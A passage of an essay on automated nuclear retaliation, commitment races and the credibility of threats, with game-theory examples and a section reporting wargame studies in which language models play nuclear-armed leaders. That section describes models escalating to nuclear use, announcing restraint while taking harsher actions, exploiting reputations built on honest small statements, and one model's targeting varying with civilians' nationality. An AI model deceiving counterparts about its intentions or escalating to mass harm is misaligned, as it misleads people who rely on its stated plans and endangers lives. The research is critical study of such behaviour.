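A machine can also apply a clear rule correctly to false information. Horowitz believes nuclear war could easily have started in 1983 if Stanislav Petrov had trusted the false warning from Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, instead of reporting a malfunction. Oko did not use machine learning, and better launch software would not have helped if it had relied on the same faulty report. A program with the rule "launch if Oko reports an attack", and no override, would have started a war by following its rule correctly.

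To avoid that, the program would have needed to work out how likely the report was to be true. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm one night in 1,000. False alarms then outnumber real attacks by a hundred to one, so an alarm is only about 1% likely to be genuine. For an alarm to be 99% likely to be genuine, the system could raise only one false alarm in roughly ten million nights, or about 27,000 years.

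A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each sensor raises a false alarm one night in 1,000, both would do so together one night in a million, and a joint alarm would have about a 91% chance of being genuine. These figures would not hold if the sensors shared a software fault or an enemy fed false data to both. The machine would also need to recognise conditions that its designers had never tested. A person can do this by deciding that a report makes no sense, but a fixed program can only apply the checks that somebody wrote into it.

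Perimeter's reported trigger rule avoided this mistake, because a faulty satellite could not have produced ground shock and radiation. But a machine with such a rule must wait until the first weapons have landed, and must survive them.

Keeping an officer in charge does not solve the problem if the officer defers to the machine. Horowitz describes research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. So a rival that knows a human can override the machine still has to judge whether the human would.

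### When both sides commit

Two governments can both be honest and still collide if each commits before learning what the other has done. The game of chicken is again an example, with payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for yielding alone, 0 if both yield and −5 for a collision.

Now suppose each government secretly decides whether to activate a machine that will stand firm on its behalf. The commitment takes hold with probability *q*, since the machine may fail or somebody may disable it. A government without a working commitment yields to one that has one. If the rival tries to commit, trying as well is worth

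−5*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = −5*q*²

on average, while holding back is worth −*q*.

If *q* is below one-fifth, trying is always better, so both governments try. If *q* is higher, there is an equilibrium in which each tries with probability 1/(5*q*), or about 22% of the time at *q* = 0.9. Each side then ends up committed with probability one-fifth, and they collide 4% of the time, for any *q* above one-fifth. Better machines don't raise the risk of collision in this range of the model, because governments use them less often when they have more to fear from the other side's.

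That reassuring result depends on each government judging the other correctly. Suppose the machines are fully reliable, but each government thinks the other has only a 10% chance of having committed. Committing looks worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and holding back looks worth −0.1, so both governments commit and a collision is certain.

A government that lets its rival see the commitment in time can avoid this, because the rival then does better to yield. That gives both of them a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents who care only about the consequences of their actions can want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Such an agent ignores whether its present options result from someone's malicious behaviour. Faced with a machine that is already running, it yields if resisting would leave it worse off, even if discouraging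 such machines would have been better for everyone. Its rivals can predict this, so they try to commit first.

Haste makes the machines more dangerous. Suppose a year of testing would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from 10% to 1%, and the owner would lose 5 from such a launch. Skipping the tests adds an average loss of 0.45, but committing first instead of second is worth 2, so both governments skip them. If each is equally likely to finish first, neither gains anything on average from the extra risk.

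A race also encourages bluffing, because a government can announce that its machine is running while it is still building it. If the rival believes the announcement, the race ends. Otherwise both sides continue, and the rival may switch on a real machine first.

One suggested escape is to commit without thinking about what the other side might do, so that its threats have no influence. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do this easily, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal would stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Two governments that refused to consider each other's machines would not have that protection and would be in the same position as the two that collide above.

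### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, contains many examples of threats being believed and doubted. It describes 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model played itself once. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and twelve of them had an explicit deadline.

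On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

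Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, mostly tactically, but 76% of games also reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The table shows how many of its games each model escalated to these levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
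| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72–75% and Gemini at 50%. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the range from 200 to 500 it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent that trusted Claude because its early announcements were accurate would have underestimated it when the stakes rose.

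In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. On turn 18 it announced an action at level 350 but took one at level 80. Gemini, which had mentioned that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced, predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign at level 725, which the accident rule raised to all-out war. Gemini had learned to discount threats from an opponent that then carried one out, much as the German government discounted Russia's warning in 1914.

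Being believed did not prevent conflict either. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended in seven. In games without a deadline, opponents believed GPT-5.2's statements, but these usually promised restraint, and opponents took advantage of it. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

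Accidents, which happened in 86% of the games, added to the confusion because only the side that had one knew it was unintended. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, explains that the models remembered earlier turns, especially those in which an enemy's action had shocked them. An accident could therefore damage a side's reputation long afterwards. Some models decided to exploit how reckless their own accidents had made them look.

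The rules may have encouraged some of this aggression, because the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 21 games. Deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the story.

A later test with a different design produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8–22%. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. A share of answers isn't directly comparable with a share of games, because a long game offers many chances to use a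 weapon. Still, the contrast suggests that the setting matters a great deal.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. A rival that watched such a model make one decision would learn little about its next one, which is a serious defect in a system meant to carry out a declared threat.

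All three models in the King's College study now have successors. Jensen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fitoussi (2026) informally tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In one of Fitoussi's scenarios, the models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 26 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Russian and in none when they were American. Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, and Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker one. If closely related models released under the same name differ this much, Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour is poor evidence about its successors.

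Researchers also don't know why models escalate, as League and Dawson (2026) acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running their own wargame. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin would use such games to look for failures in AI systems that might influence decisions.

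None of these simulations can show how often governments would bluff or believe each other, because the models had no cities to lose, no voters and no officers who might refuse an order. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. It also suggests that the world may have been lucky since 1945, in which case human restraint is weaker than it looks. Nothing in the games shows which explanation is right. They show that a record of honest statements about small matters can be a bad guide to conduct in a crisis, and a government could exploit that as easily as a language model could.

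### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Governments would take fewer of these risks if they had less reason to automate. Horowitz expects states that are confident of surviving a first strike to be more careful with AI, because they have little to gain from a system that is faster but less reliable.

Suppose a machine would carry out retaliation in half of the cases where the ordinary chain of command would fail to. It would raise a secure state's chance of retaliating from 0.9 to 0.95, and an insecure state's from 0.2 to 0.6. If each increase of 0.1 is worth 1 and the danger of a false alarm counts as a loss of 2, the machine is worth building for the insecure state, which gains 4 before subtracting that loss, but not for the secure state, which gains only 0.5.

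Horowitz finds this consistent with the caution of American officials and with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting. The Soviet Union's reasons for building Perimeter fit the argument. But a rival can't conclude that an insecure state's declaration is true, because insecurity gives a state more reason both to build a machine and to pretend that it has built one.

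Two objections weaken the link between security and restraint. Autocrats who distrust their officers might automate even if their missiles are safe, because a machine can't refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz takes this seriously but notes that autocrats also like to keep military power in their own hands, which may make them reluctant to delegate to a machine. Faster conventional war could also push a secure state towards launching on warning if it feared losing before its leaders could decide.

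A state may also trust new technology too much. Horowitz expects users to overestimate many technologies at first and later to trust them too little. In the early period, a secure state might adopt a dangerous warning system because it thought the system was safe, not because it was desperate.

AI could undermine the confidence on which the argument rests. Drones and undersea sensors might help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, since launchers can move before a strike arrives and it is hard to communicate under water. But the owner's confidence depends on how exposed it thinks its forces are, and it may be wrong. Soviet experts' estimates of how many missiles their country could launch after a full-scale attack differed by a factor of five.

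However, insecure states also have reasons to hold back, because leaders dislike losing control over escalation and armed forces want weapons that work. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of these claims.

If the argument is right, a government can reduce the danger by not threatening its rival's deterrent. Hunting the rival's submarines may bring a military advantage, but it gives the rival a reason to automate. An agreement to keep people in control of launches would also help, though the states least confident in their forces would be the least willing to sign it.

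### What clearer rules, delays and private channels cost

The easiest way to guard against misreading is to use a clear trigger rule based on something both sides can observe. However, a clear rule may deter fewer hostile acts, because the rival learns which ones fall just short of the trigger. It also doesn't show that the machine exists, since a bluffer can declare a precise rule as easily as a vague one.

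A delay before launch gives officers time to discover a false alarm, but also time to lose their nerve. Suppose a machine without a delay launches with probability 0.9 if the rival crosses the line and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that a delay in which officers can cancel lowers these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.01. The next table applies the earlier formula for threats that can go off by accident, assuming the rival gains 10 from crossing the line.

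| Loss if the machine acts | Belief needed without a delay | Belief needed with a delay | Does the delayed threat (0.5) still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.19 | 0.109 | Yes, easily |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.505 | No, by a narrow margin |

The owner of a very destructive machine can therefore tolerate a delay, and has the most to lose from a false alarm. The owner may still refuse a delay if it fears that an attack would destroy the machine in that time.

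A delay could also slow a commitment race. Under one proposal, no commitment would bind anyone until a fixed period had passed, and each side could then confirm or withdraw its own after seeing the other's. Two governments with conflicting commitments would learn of the conflict before either was bound. They would still have to settle which of them should withdraw, and each might wait until the last moment for the other to do it. A rule that cancelled both commitments whenever they conflicted would prevent both from taking effect, but either side could then block the other's threat by filing an opposing commitment.

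Private channels work best when the two sides want the same thing. An owner who doesn't want its machine to fire has a reason to tell a rival what would trigger it, although it may exaggerate a little to be safe. A message that a launch was an accident is harder to believe, because an attacker would send the same message. Horowitz notes that accidents are especially difficult to prove when software is involved. He expects agreements to share information about autonomous systems to work best in peacetime.

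Even a private question can reveal too much. In July 1914 the German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because he did not want to reveal how strongly Germany was backing Austria. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen how urgently Germany needed a stronger warning. Similarly, a government that asks whether a rival's machine is switched on suggests that it is thinking about crossing the line.

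During a false alarm, the most useful private message to a frightened rival would be that officers can still stop the launch. This might persuade the rival not to fire first, but it would also confirm that the machine has an override, and the rival would remember that in the next crisis.
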